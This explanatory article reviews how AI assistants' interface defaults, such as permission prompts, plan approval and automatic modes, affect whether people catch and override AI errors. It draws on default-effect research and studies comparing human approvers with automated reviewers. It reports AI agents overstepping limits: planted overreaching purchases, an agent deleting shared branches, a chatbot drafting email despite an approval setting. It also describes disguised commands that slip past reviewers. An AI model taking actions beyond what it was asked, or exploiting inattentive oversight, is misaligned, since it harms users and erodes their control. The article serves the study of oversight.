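# How Interface Defaults in AI Assistants Affect Whether Users Check and Override Them

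## What counts as a default in an AI assistant, and what counts as oversight?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built around a large language model, that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks in other software. When it can take actions such as editing files, sending email or paying out money, people tend to call it an AI agent. These products have settings that control how much of the work a person sees before it takes effect. Users can often change these settings, but the company that ships the product, or an administrator at the user's workplace, chooses the initial ones.

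In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause at some point to let a person allow or refuse an action. How much protection the pause gives depends on what the person does during it.

### One task under four settings

A customer writes to an online shop to say that one item in a three-item order, a $60 kettle, arrived cracked. A support worker passes the message to an AI assistant and asks it to reply and issue a refund. The assistant mistakenly prepares a refund for the whole order, $180.

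| Setting | What the worker sees | What the worker can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before each step | Separate requests to look up the order, pay the refund and send the reply | Each step, just before it happens |
| Shows a plan first | A short list of intended steps | The whole job; single steps only if the product asks again later |
| Leaves a draft to edit | A finished reply in the message box | Any word of the reply, until the worker presses send |
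| Acts and reports afterwards | A note that the customer has a reply and a refund | Nothing already done; the worker can only try to repair it |

The worker could catch the error in any of the first three settings, but none guarantees that it is easy to see. A request to pay the refund may show the amount or only the name of the operation. A plan that reads "refund the order" looks fine to anyone who has forgotten the other two items. In the draft, the $180 figure appears in the middle of an apology.

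Real products mix these settings. In Zendesk's customer-service software, a feature called auto assist puts a suggested reply where the worker would otherwise type, and sends it to the customer only after the worker approves it, according to *About auto assist*. *Creating and managing actions for auto assist* lists built-in actions that refund either a whole order or selected items from the online-shop platform Shopify, the same two actions that the assistant in the example confuses. The worker can rewrite the draft reply but can only say yes or no to the refund, because suggested actions cannot be edited, according to *Using auto assist to solve tickets*. Administrators can also mark custom actions as "pre-approved", and Zendesk then runs those without asking the worker.

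Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a similar range in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a written plan, which the user can open and rewrite. A third mode changes files in the working folder without asking and leaves the user to review the changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second AI model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. When a plan is ready, one of the options approves it and also switches on auto mode, so with one click the user accepts the plan and hands approval of the individual steps to the second model.

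### Three kinds of default

A default is what a product does when the user has made no choice. A setting labeled "default" may not be the default in this sense. In Claude Code's settings files, the value `default` still means Manual mode, but new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans normally start in auto mode. When an administrator deliberately marks an action as pre-approved, the setting is still a default for the support worker, who did not choose it.

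The most visible kind of default is whether the assistant asks for the user's approval before acting. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to turn this off. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no way to approve or deny anything and accessed Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even under a setting named "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner conclude that asking by default can create the appearance of control while the user's actual control shrinks.

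Another kind of default is what the product shows first and what it hides. Wang and colleagues sort approval requests by how much information they give the user. The least informative is "Allow this action?" with no context. Other products show the raw command, the command with an explanation of the risk, or a file before and after the change. The requests most common in daily use, which appear once per command, show the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports about agents and file systems, and counts 31 in which the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The order of information is also a default of this kind, such as whether a person sees the AI's answer before forming their own.

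The remaining kind of default is content the product has already filled in, such as the reply in the message box, the amount in a refund form, or a ticked box. It does not interrupt anyone. A worker who changes nothing sends the assistant's words, and in Zendesk's editor the "Undo" button restores the AI's version.

Some of these defaults can help oversight while others in the same product hinder it. A shop's software could ask for approval before every refund but hide the amount, or show everything clearly in a report that arrives too late to act on. Defaults steer people partly because changing them takes effort and partly because people read them as advice. A permission prompt and a pre-written letter may not steer people to the same degree, so a result about one is at best weak evidence about the other.

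### What oversight requires

Oversight means that a user checks an AI's output or action and can correct, refuse or stop it. It has three parts. For example, a support worker reviewing an AI's refund has to notice that it is for $180, judge that it should be $60, and be able to change or stop it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power, meaning that some available action would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning that they know about the risk and what would help. They also need self-control, so that they are in charge of what they do, and fitting intentions, so that they want to do the job. This section simplifies that account to noticing and judging, which both fall under epistemic access, and being able to act, which is causal power. Self-control and intentions depend more on the person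 than on the interface, though an interface can probably weaken them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives fatigue as one way to lose self-control, and a worker facing the fiftieth request of the afternoon may well be tired.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight more strictly, as a deliberate activity of people whom an organisation has assigned and trained to monitor a system and intervene. Their definition is meant for high-risk settings such as radiology departments. Most users of AI assistants have no such assignment. They check output on the side while trying to close a ticket or get code working, so a definition that fits them must also include untrained and informal checking. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real ability to do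 so, and this applies to both groups.

A click on "approve" shows only that the person had a chance to act. People can click without noticing what they are approving, as when they clear a prompt to get back to work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. While 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, so the careful share is more likely too high than too low. People can also approve without sound judgement because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. One programmer they interviewed had approved an action expecting one thing and watched the agent do another. An approval may not even involve a person. In a sample program from OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, a support agent pauses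 before cancelling a customer's order, and the program prints "Approval required" and then approves the cancellation itself in the next line. This is presumably a stand-in for a real reviewer, but a log of approvals would look the same either way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks agents by the role left to the user, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for products that make the user an approver.

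People also check an agent's work without an approval prompt. Of the same 107 practitioners, 69.2% told Salerno and colleagues that they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result after the agent finishes. A programmer who turns off every approval prompt but reads the finished code line by line may exercise more oversight than one who approves forty commands in an hour.

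Users also seem to see checking and approving as different activities. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. Of these, 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and the same share agreed that they prefer to approve a chatbot's actions before it does anything automatically. But satisfaction with the chatbot correlated more strongly with wanting to approve (0.39) than with double-checking (0.21). This is thin evidence, because the survey measured approving and checking with only one question each, but it fits the idea that people can have reasons to value being asked for approval besides catching errors.

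### Four ways to measure it

Approval rate is the share of permission prompts that users accept. Catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous items that a reviewer blocks, and false rejection rate is the share of good items that a reviewer blocks. Override rate is the share of an AI's outputs that users change, replace or decline to follow. It suits advice and drafts, which may not come with a permission prompt.

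Approval rate is the easiest to collect, since any product can log clicks, and it says the least about checking. Let p be the share of prompts that are bad, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate. Then:

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c)

When few prompts are dangerous, the catch rate has little effect on the approval rate. Suppose 3 prompts in 100 are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only those three has an approval rate of 97% and a catch rate of 100%, while one who refuses three harmless prompts instead has the same approval rate and a catch rate of zero. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code prompts in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is therefore compatible with either catch rate.

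Researchers can measure a catch rate only if they know which items were bad, so they usually plant them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were planted to go beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass nobody had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

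Yan reports the two figures together because a person can raise the catch rate by refusing more requests. Someone who refused 60% of all requests at random would catch as much overreach as these participants did, but would also block about 60% of the legitimate requests. The group's overall approval rate works out to about 73%, far below Anthropic's figure. The difference is weak evidence about who was more careful, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, while most commands in ordinary coding are presumably harmless.

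A catch rate also depends on who decides what counts as wrong. One of Yan's seven overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 participants allowed it. They may have missed that no one had asked for the call, or they may have thought it was a good idea. Excluding that action raises the group's catch rate to about 68%. Yan treats whether the task authorised an action as separate from whether the participant wanted it.

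Override rates are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Users may reject a plan because it is dangerous or clumsy, or because seeing it written down changed their minds about what they wanted, so the higher rate doesn't establish that they read plans more closely. A low override rate is appropriate if the AI is nearly always right.

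### Clicking and checking

Researchers use three terms for ways that checking fails. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including what users could see for themselves. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and it is the result that matters in practice. Habituation is paying less attention to a message after seeing it repeatedly, which can happen even when the user does not trust the machine. A programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that after enough similar requests, "I stopped caring". The distinction matters for design because showing fewer prompts might reduce habituation but do nothing for a worker who believes the assistant's arithmetic.

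The central question is whether a default changes how much people check or only how often they click. Suppose the shop switches its assistant from asking before each refund to paying refunds and reporting them afterwards. The number of clicks falls to zero whether or not the support worker had been reading the amounts. If the worker had been reading them, the shop has lost a safeguard and will pay out $120 too much for the kettle. If the worker had been approving everything unread, the shop would have lost that money anyway, and a daily list of refunds might get more attention than the prompts did.

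## How strongly do defaults steer people in general?

Most of the best-known research on defaults predates AI assistants and deals with decisions such as joining a pension plan, registering as an organ donor or buying car insurance. Researchers usually compare an opt-in version of a choice, where people get something only if they ask for it, with an opt-out version, where they get it unless they refuse. The default effect is the difference in how many people end up with it. These studies give a fair idea of how often people leave a setting alone, but they are less informative about how carefully people do a task that a setting requires of them.

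### Pensions and organ donation

In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a company that offered a 401(k), an American retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. The company enrolled some employees automatically, with the right to leave, while others had to sign up themselves. Automatic enrolment made employees 50% more likely to take part, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019).

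Madrian and Shea report, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), that the vast majority of employees who joined this way also kept the preset contribution rate and the preset investment, a combination that only a tiny fraction of the other employees had picked. Their simulations suggested that after a few years automatic enrolment might even lower total savings. As a hypothetical example, if half of a workforce signs up unprompted and saves 8% of pay, the average across all employees is 4%. If automatic enrolment brings in 90% of the workforce and they all stay at a preset 3%, the average drops to 2.7%, even though participation has nearly doubled. The actual effect depends on how soon people raise their contributions, but higher enrolment alone doesn't show that total savings have risen.

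In an online experiment on organ donation, published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new state. Some were shown the state's default, which they could change with one mouse click. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. Another group had to choose with no preset answer, and 79% of them agreed.

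Most of the 40-point difference came from the opt-in default. Consent was 37 points lower under that default than in the group that had no default and had to choose. Under the opt-out default, consent was three points higher than in that group, a difference that was not statistically significant. A default has little effect when most people would choose the same option anyway.

Johnson and Goldstein then compared donor consent rates across European countries. In four opt-in countries, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) of people counted as consenting donors. In the opt-out countries, the share ranged from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria. The often-cited gap of "nearly 60 percentage points" is between Sweden and the Netherlands, the closest pair across the two groups, so the typical gap was larger. The Dutch government had sent more than 12 million letters asking people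 to register, in a country of 15.8 million, without changing the rate.

In an opt-out country, these percentages count everyone who has not filed an objection as consenting, including people who have never thought about it. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent behavioural scientists get the study wrong. He quotes Dan Ariely, who describes the chart as showing how many people are willing to donate and, a few lines later, as showing levels of donation.

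Defaults had a much smaller effect on actual donations. Using data from 1991 to 2001 and controlling for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raises the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16%. They also cite an analysis by Gimbel and colleagues, which covered more of Eastern Europe and put the increase at 56%. Both estimates compare countries that differ in many other ways, so the default's effect may be smaller than either estimate. Registration leads to a donation only if the family doesn't object, the doctors are willing to proceed and a suitable recipient exists. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends spending on the hospital services that recover and transplant organs.

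In both cases the default had its largest effect on what it set directly, a person's recorded status in a payroll system or donor register. The effect on savings or transplants, which depended on what people did next, was smaller or uncertain.

### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in, covering 73,675 people. Since some studies measured dollars and others counted yes-or-no answers, they converted every result to a common scale called Cohen's d:

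d = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) / standard deviation

The pooled result was d = 0.68, which means the opt-out and opt-in averages differed by 0.68 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. If the outcome were the amount people save, and savings followed a bell curve, the average person under opt-out would save more than about three quarters of the people under opt-in.

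For yes-or-no choices, the conversion to d stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so quite different percentage-point changes can give the same d. A rise from 33% to 67% gives a d of about 0.68, and so does a rise from 2% to 21%. The average difference in the 38 yes-or-no comparisons was 27 percentage points, which is probably the more useful number to remember.

Neither number reliably predicts how well a default will work in a particular setting. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and two found that the default backfired. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation between results. Defaults worked better in purchasing decisions and seemed to work less well in environmental ones. Their effects did not differ detectably between field and laboratory studies, or between online and offline defaults.

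This last result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the research to software, but a typical online default in this literature is a preselected product in a web shop, which a customer deals with once. Johnson and Goldstein cite studies that found large default effects, including some on how people choose internet privacy policies. *Meaningless Means #1*, a blog post by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), mentions an example closer to everyday work, a medical study where defaults had large effects on whether doctors prescribed generic drugs. Doctors prescribe many times a day, so a default can evidently keep influencing a decision that people make repeatedly.

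Defaults also seem to steer people more when they decide quickly. In four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, White and colleagues found that defaults favouring the desired action had a trivial advantage or none when people took longer (*The Limits of Defaults*, 2021). A support worker with a queue of tickets presumably decides fairly quickly.

### How much survives correction for unpublished studies

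Defaults may steer people less than published studies suggest. Researchers are more likely to write up a statistically significant result, and journals are more likely to publish it. A small study reaches significance only when its estimate happens to be large, so published estimates from small studies tend to be too large.

Most of the debate about this has concerned nudges, a broader category that includes defaults. A nudge changes how a choice looks or works without forbidding anything or changing the financial incentives much. Reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with the neighbours' electricity use are other examples. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 400 effects from over 200 publications. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data by averaging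 over several models of publication bias, giving more weight to the models that fit best. They did this once with all the estimates and once with only the most precise estimate from each study. The table compares their results with the uncorrected ones and with a smaller pooled estimate from *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*.

| Source | What it covers | Average effect (d) |
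|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults, 58 comparisons | 0.68 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Defaults | 0.62 |
| *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* | Defaults, 14 effects | 0.58 |
| Mertens and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 |
| Maier and colleagues | "Structure" nudges, including defaults, corrected | 0.12 or 0.23 |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges, corrected | 0.04 or 0.11 |

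The title of the Maier paper is stronger than its evidence on "structure" nudges, the group that includes defaults. The paper did not estimate defaults separately from the rest of this group, which also covers changes to the range of options. For the group as a whole, the evidence was balanced in one analysis and favoured a real effect by about three to one in the other. The plausible range for the effect size ran from zero to more than 0.4 in both. Nudges that supply information or help people follow through on their intentions had an estimated effect of roughly zero, with clear evidence against an average effect.

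*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), a second reply to Mertens and colleagues, also reduced the overall average effect to about zero but named defaults as an exception. Goldstein, who co-wrote both this reply and the organ-donation study, knows the evidence on defaults well but has a stake in it.

Other critics think the corrections are too large. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the estimates in the Mertens data are positive, and that the correction models assume the true effects follow a bell curve. Many small positive effects with a long tail of large ones look like the right half of such a curve, so the models treat the left half as results that researchers never published. The same pattern could also arise if most nudges have a small effect, a few have a large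 one and hardly any backfire, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

This is a good objection to reading "zero on average" as "no effect", but the article's alternative is less convincing. It averages only the positive part of each fitted curve, which gives 0.26 and 0.44. With the spreads these models estimate, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero would average about 0.24 and 0.40, even though nudges would then do as much harm as good.

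Simmons and colleagues object to averaging such different things at all. The largest food effect in the Mertens data, d = 3.08, comes from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta on some days and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who helped run the study, told Simmons and colleagues that it involved no nudging. They also suggest that bias could make the effect of defaults look too small, because researchers may not bother to study an effect that everyone already expects. Jachimowicz and colleagues found a hint of this when their test for missing studies implied that eight were absent and that including them would raise the average to 0.80. They advise caution, however, because tests for publication bias can be unreliable when results vary this much.

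Comparing published studies with a complete record of trials avoids some of this guesswork. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of that difference and that different kinds of nudge explain most of the rest.

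The sample behind the 1.4-point figure contains no defaults, so the figure isn't evidence against them, though people sometimes cite it that way. Only one of the units' trials had changed a default, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded it so that they could compare like with like. The nudges they counted were mostly letters and emails with simpler wording, reminders or social comparisons. They add that institutional constraints largely kept the units from changing defaults, which tend to have larger effects. Their study does show that published results can differ substantially from the full record, which matters here because the pooled estimates for defaults come largely from published work.

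*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in an even broader pool of 269 meta-analyses, covering incentives, nudges and similar measures. The average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction, and effects again differed greatly between interventions.

Defaults are among the stronger tools of this kind, and their average effect is unlikely to be zero. The 27-point estimate is more likely too high than too low. The plausible effects of a new setting in a new product vary so widely that a company would have to run its own test to find out how much the default matters.

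### Three reasons people stay with a default

Johnson and Goldstein proposed three explanations for why defaults influence people. Changing a default takes effort. People may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. And a default can become a reference point, so people judge the alternatives by what they would lose by switching.

Effort can't fully explain the effect of defaults, because people in the organ-donation experiment could change the answer with a single click and the gap was still 40 points. To compare the explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to bring each one into play. Effects were 0.32 larger for each point, on a scale from 0 to 2, that a default looked like a recommendation. They were 0.31 larger for defaults that looked like the existing state of affairs than for those that didn't.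 Effort made no measurable difference to the size of the effect.

The result for effort is weak evidence because the studies hardly varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments and companies do vary this. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. The ratings are also outsiders' guesses about what people were thinking. The result for reference points became borderline under a stricter statistical method.

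Each explanation predicts something different about the settings of an AI assistant.

If defaults stick because changing them takes effort, users will change a setting three menus deep less often than a switch beside the message box. Living with a setting can take effort too. An assistant that asks before every action makes its user click each time, while one that acts on its own requires no effort until something goes wrong. Effort would then lead people to abandon a default of asking and keep a default of not asking, so it is unsurprising that some users turn permission prompts off.

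If people read defaults as advice, they infer from a product's default setting how much checking the company thinks the product needs. A programmer whose coding agent starts in an automatic mode may conclude that the developer has tested it and found it safe. This inference depends on trust in the company. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. The same default could therefore have more influence on users who trust the vendor than on those who don't. It could also affect how carefully people check, because someone reassured by the default has less reason to look hard at a request that does appear.

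A user's reference point depends on their history. Someone who has approved commands for a year may feel that turning the prompts off means giving up protection, while a new user who has only known the automatic mode may feel that turning them on means losing speed. After a company changes its default, established users and newcomers should therefore settle on different settings, even if they do the same work and have the same options.

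A company could test these explanations separately with fairly simple comparisons. Moving a switch to a more prominent place without changing its initial position mainly affects the effort needed to override the default. Adding the word "recommended" affects what the company appears to advise. Comparing old and new users after the default changes would give some evidence on reference points, although the two groups probably also differ in experience.

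### Why a pension is a poor model for checking

An employee who stays in a pension plan has nothing more to do, because the payroll system deducts the contribution every month. Inattention helps the default succeed, since people who never think about their pension don't leave the plan.

By contrast, a default that makes someone review an AI's work requires them to keep concentrating, and they can stop at any point without changing the setting. If the shop from the kettle example sets its assistant to ask before each refund, the support worker has to read the amount, remember the complaint and compare the two for every request. Participants in Yan's study of agent overreach took about eight seconds per decision. At that pace, fifty requests a day would take nearly seven minutes of concentration.

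Defaults can steer people even in repetitive work, but the result of not paying attention depends on the task. Doctors write prescriptions all day, and a default still changes which drugs they prescribe, because a doctor who doesn't pay attention to the preset option prescribes the generic. A support worker who clicks to clear a refund request without paying attention could, for example, refund $180 for a $60 kettle.

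The usual measure of success doesn't work for AI assistants either. Pension researchers count how many people stay enrolled, and the equivalent would be the share of users who leave the prompts on. In Yan's study, everyone in one group had to approve every action, yet about 40% of the overreaching actions still got through. Organ donation is a closer comparison than pensions. An opt-out law can put nearly everyone on the register, but a transplant still depends on families and hospital staff, and donations rose far less than registrations.

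Defaults that remove checking are much more like pension defaults. If the shop sets its assistant to pay refunds without asking, every later refund goes out without prior review, with no effort or cooperation needed from anyone. The general research therefore gives better grounds for expecting a default to remove review than to produce it.

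## Do people catch mistakes when an AI agent asks permission?

Asking before each action helps only if users refuse the actions they should. Anthropic reported the largest experiment on this in its August 2026 article announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The experiment compared people answering permission prompts with the automated reviewer that takes their place in auto mode.

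### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

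The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 that it let through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The less obvious commands probably got past both, although six cases are weak evidence.

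Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early on and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers in each group, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the swapped prompt at random. Even if it did, only testers who got through at least 50 prompts could see a dangerous command that late. People who click quickly get through more prompts and are presumably also more likely to miss things, so the late group could do worse even if nobody's attention declined.

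We also don't know how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Claude Code's real users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers behaved similarly, they refused dangerous commands more than four times as often as harmless ones, so some of them were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, a refusal rate of 5% would be barely distinguishable from the usual 3%. This comparison is rough because it mixes two groups of people, but it suggests that late in a session, the content of a prompt had little effect on whether testers refused it.

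### Would developers do better on their own projects?

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify a change it was about to make. It recorded the decisions, and the published counts are consistent with one another. But the article leaves out the commands and the instructions to testers, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was in the commands described as "clearly dangerous".

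It is also unclear who the testers were. They are "professional testers" in the article's text but "paid developers" in a chart caption that Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, reproduces on his blog. The difference matters because a professional tester may not be fluent in shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to operate a computer. Anthropic relied on users having that skill when it first released Claude Code. According to its *How we contain Claude across products*, the typical user is a developer who can read such commands and probably has the expertise to judge the risk.

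The testers had little reason to protect the files. In the survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who assumed the study environment was disposable had a sensible reason to approve a deletion, so 13.6% is probably an underestimate for developers working on code they care about.

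Other features of the study should have made the task easier. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The swapped command was also unrelated to what the agent was doing, which should have made it stand out. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected, and 76.6% when it involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

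Real mistakes often look more plausible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but a person who had just asked for a clean-up could easily approve the deletion.

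These doubts make the true catch rate very uncertain, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the comparison. Even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half of the reviewer's 89%.

However, the comparison is with typical users, and some people are much more careful. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Willison accepts that the reviewer is better than constantly asking a human to confirm, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

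### People catch more when they expect threats

Two other studies found much higher catch rates among people who had more reason to look. One is Yan's study of agent overreach. The other uses a browser game, which Wauters (2026) describes in his blog post *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are attacks. Wauters collected 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays.

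| Study | Share of prompts that were bad | What people saw | Catch rate | Good items refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | A command in a permission prompt | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | A description in plain language | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Wauters | About 34% | A command, with a log of earlier steps | About 66% | Up to 59% for a single command |

The game's players did best on obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, catching 88.3% of them. They caught 65% of commands that reached outside the task, such as one that displays the user's cloud-service passwords. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. Lack of knowledge among the testers could explain part of the gap, since the game spread through the programmers' forum Hacker News and presumably attracted people who know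 their commands. But it seems unlikely to explain all of it, because players also knew that threats were common and that spotting them was the point of the game.

Some of the players' success came from refusing too many commands. While 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so and blocked no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players refused 45% of the time when asked to approve a routine command that deletes the output of an earlier build, and 59% of the time when the command pointed a package installer at a company's internal server. A developer who did this at work would constantly interrupt the agent. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved everything.

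Players missed `npm run analyze` most often, approving it 64.7% of the time. It looks like a routine request to analyse a project, but it runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log showed the script's text just above the prompt, but that was not enough to make most players use the information. Across three commands disguised in this way, players missed 52.5% of attacks, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that steal data or run hostile code. Players were under time pressure, so they may have skipped a log that they would have read at work.

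The game also gives some evidence on fatigue. Wauters grouped plays by the number of commands the player completed, which partly avoids comparing fast clickers with slow ones. He also left out players who blocked everything. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end. He notes that the stress of the clock running out, rather than fatigue, could explain this. A game lasting a few minutes also can't show what happens after weeks of use.

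Yan's participants had an easier task in some ways. They only had to supervise, and each prompt described the action in plain words, including the amount of money, the data or the recipient. Before starting, they had also answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do in similar cases. Their answers varied a good deal by action. Of 34 people, 27 refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, and 22 refused to let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

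Wang and colleagues found that prompts in real coding work usually show only a raw command. Dangerous commands are also presumably much rarer there. The high catch rates in the game and in Yan's study are therefore better evidence of what people can do when they are looking for problems than of what they do on a working day.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Vendors have far more data on ordinary use, but most of it is approval rates. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report 97.1% for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Their figure covers one week of interactive command-line sessions, in which Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of the actions it took with its tools.

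Anthropic concludes from the 97% approval rate that many users are "clicking through reflexively". That may well be true, and the experiment with testers supports it, but the approval rate alone doesn't. Suppose 0.5% of prompts are dangerous, or 50 in every 10,000. The table compares a careful reviewer, who catches all 50 but refuses 2.5% of safe commands, with an inattentive one, who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands and refuses slightly more of the safe ones.

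| Out of 10,000 prompts | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused, out of 50 | 50 | 7 |
| Safe commands refused, out of 9,950 | 249 | 292 |
| Dangerous commands approved | 0 | 43 |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.0% |

At 100 prompts a day, the inattentive reviewer would let through about two dangerous commands in a five-day week and the careful one none.

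Careful people normally refuse some safe commands. They may have changed their minds, prefer another method, or want to do the step by hand. Salerno and colleagues heard from one practitioner who would rather do deletions themselves, even justified ones.

The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from a change in the approval rate. If users go from catching every dangerous command to catching none, the approval rate rises only by the share of prompts that are dangerous. If that share is 0.5%, the rise is half a percentage point. Worse catching could explain the whole rise from 93% to 97% in Claude Code only if at least 4% of prompts were dangerous. If fewer were, users must also have refused a smaller share of safe prompts. They might have become less attentive, the agent might have made fewer clumsy requests, or people who refuse a lot might have moved to other settings. Anthropic doesn't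 break the figure down.

The 0.5% is an assumption, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many prompts in ordinary use are dangerous. Kiro, which now offers its own automated reviewer, has data that give a rough indication. In a week of use inside Amazon, the reviewer approved about 97% of the actions it reviewed, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. These are one model's judgements, and they cover only actions that no permission rule had already settled. But if they are roughly right, a user who read every prompt closely would also approve nearly all of them.

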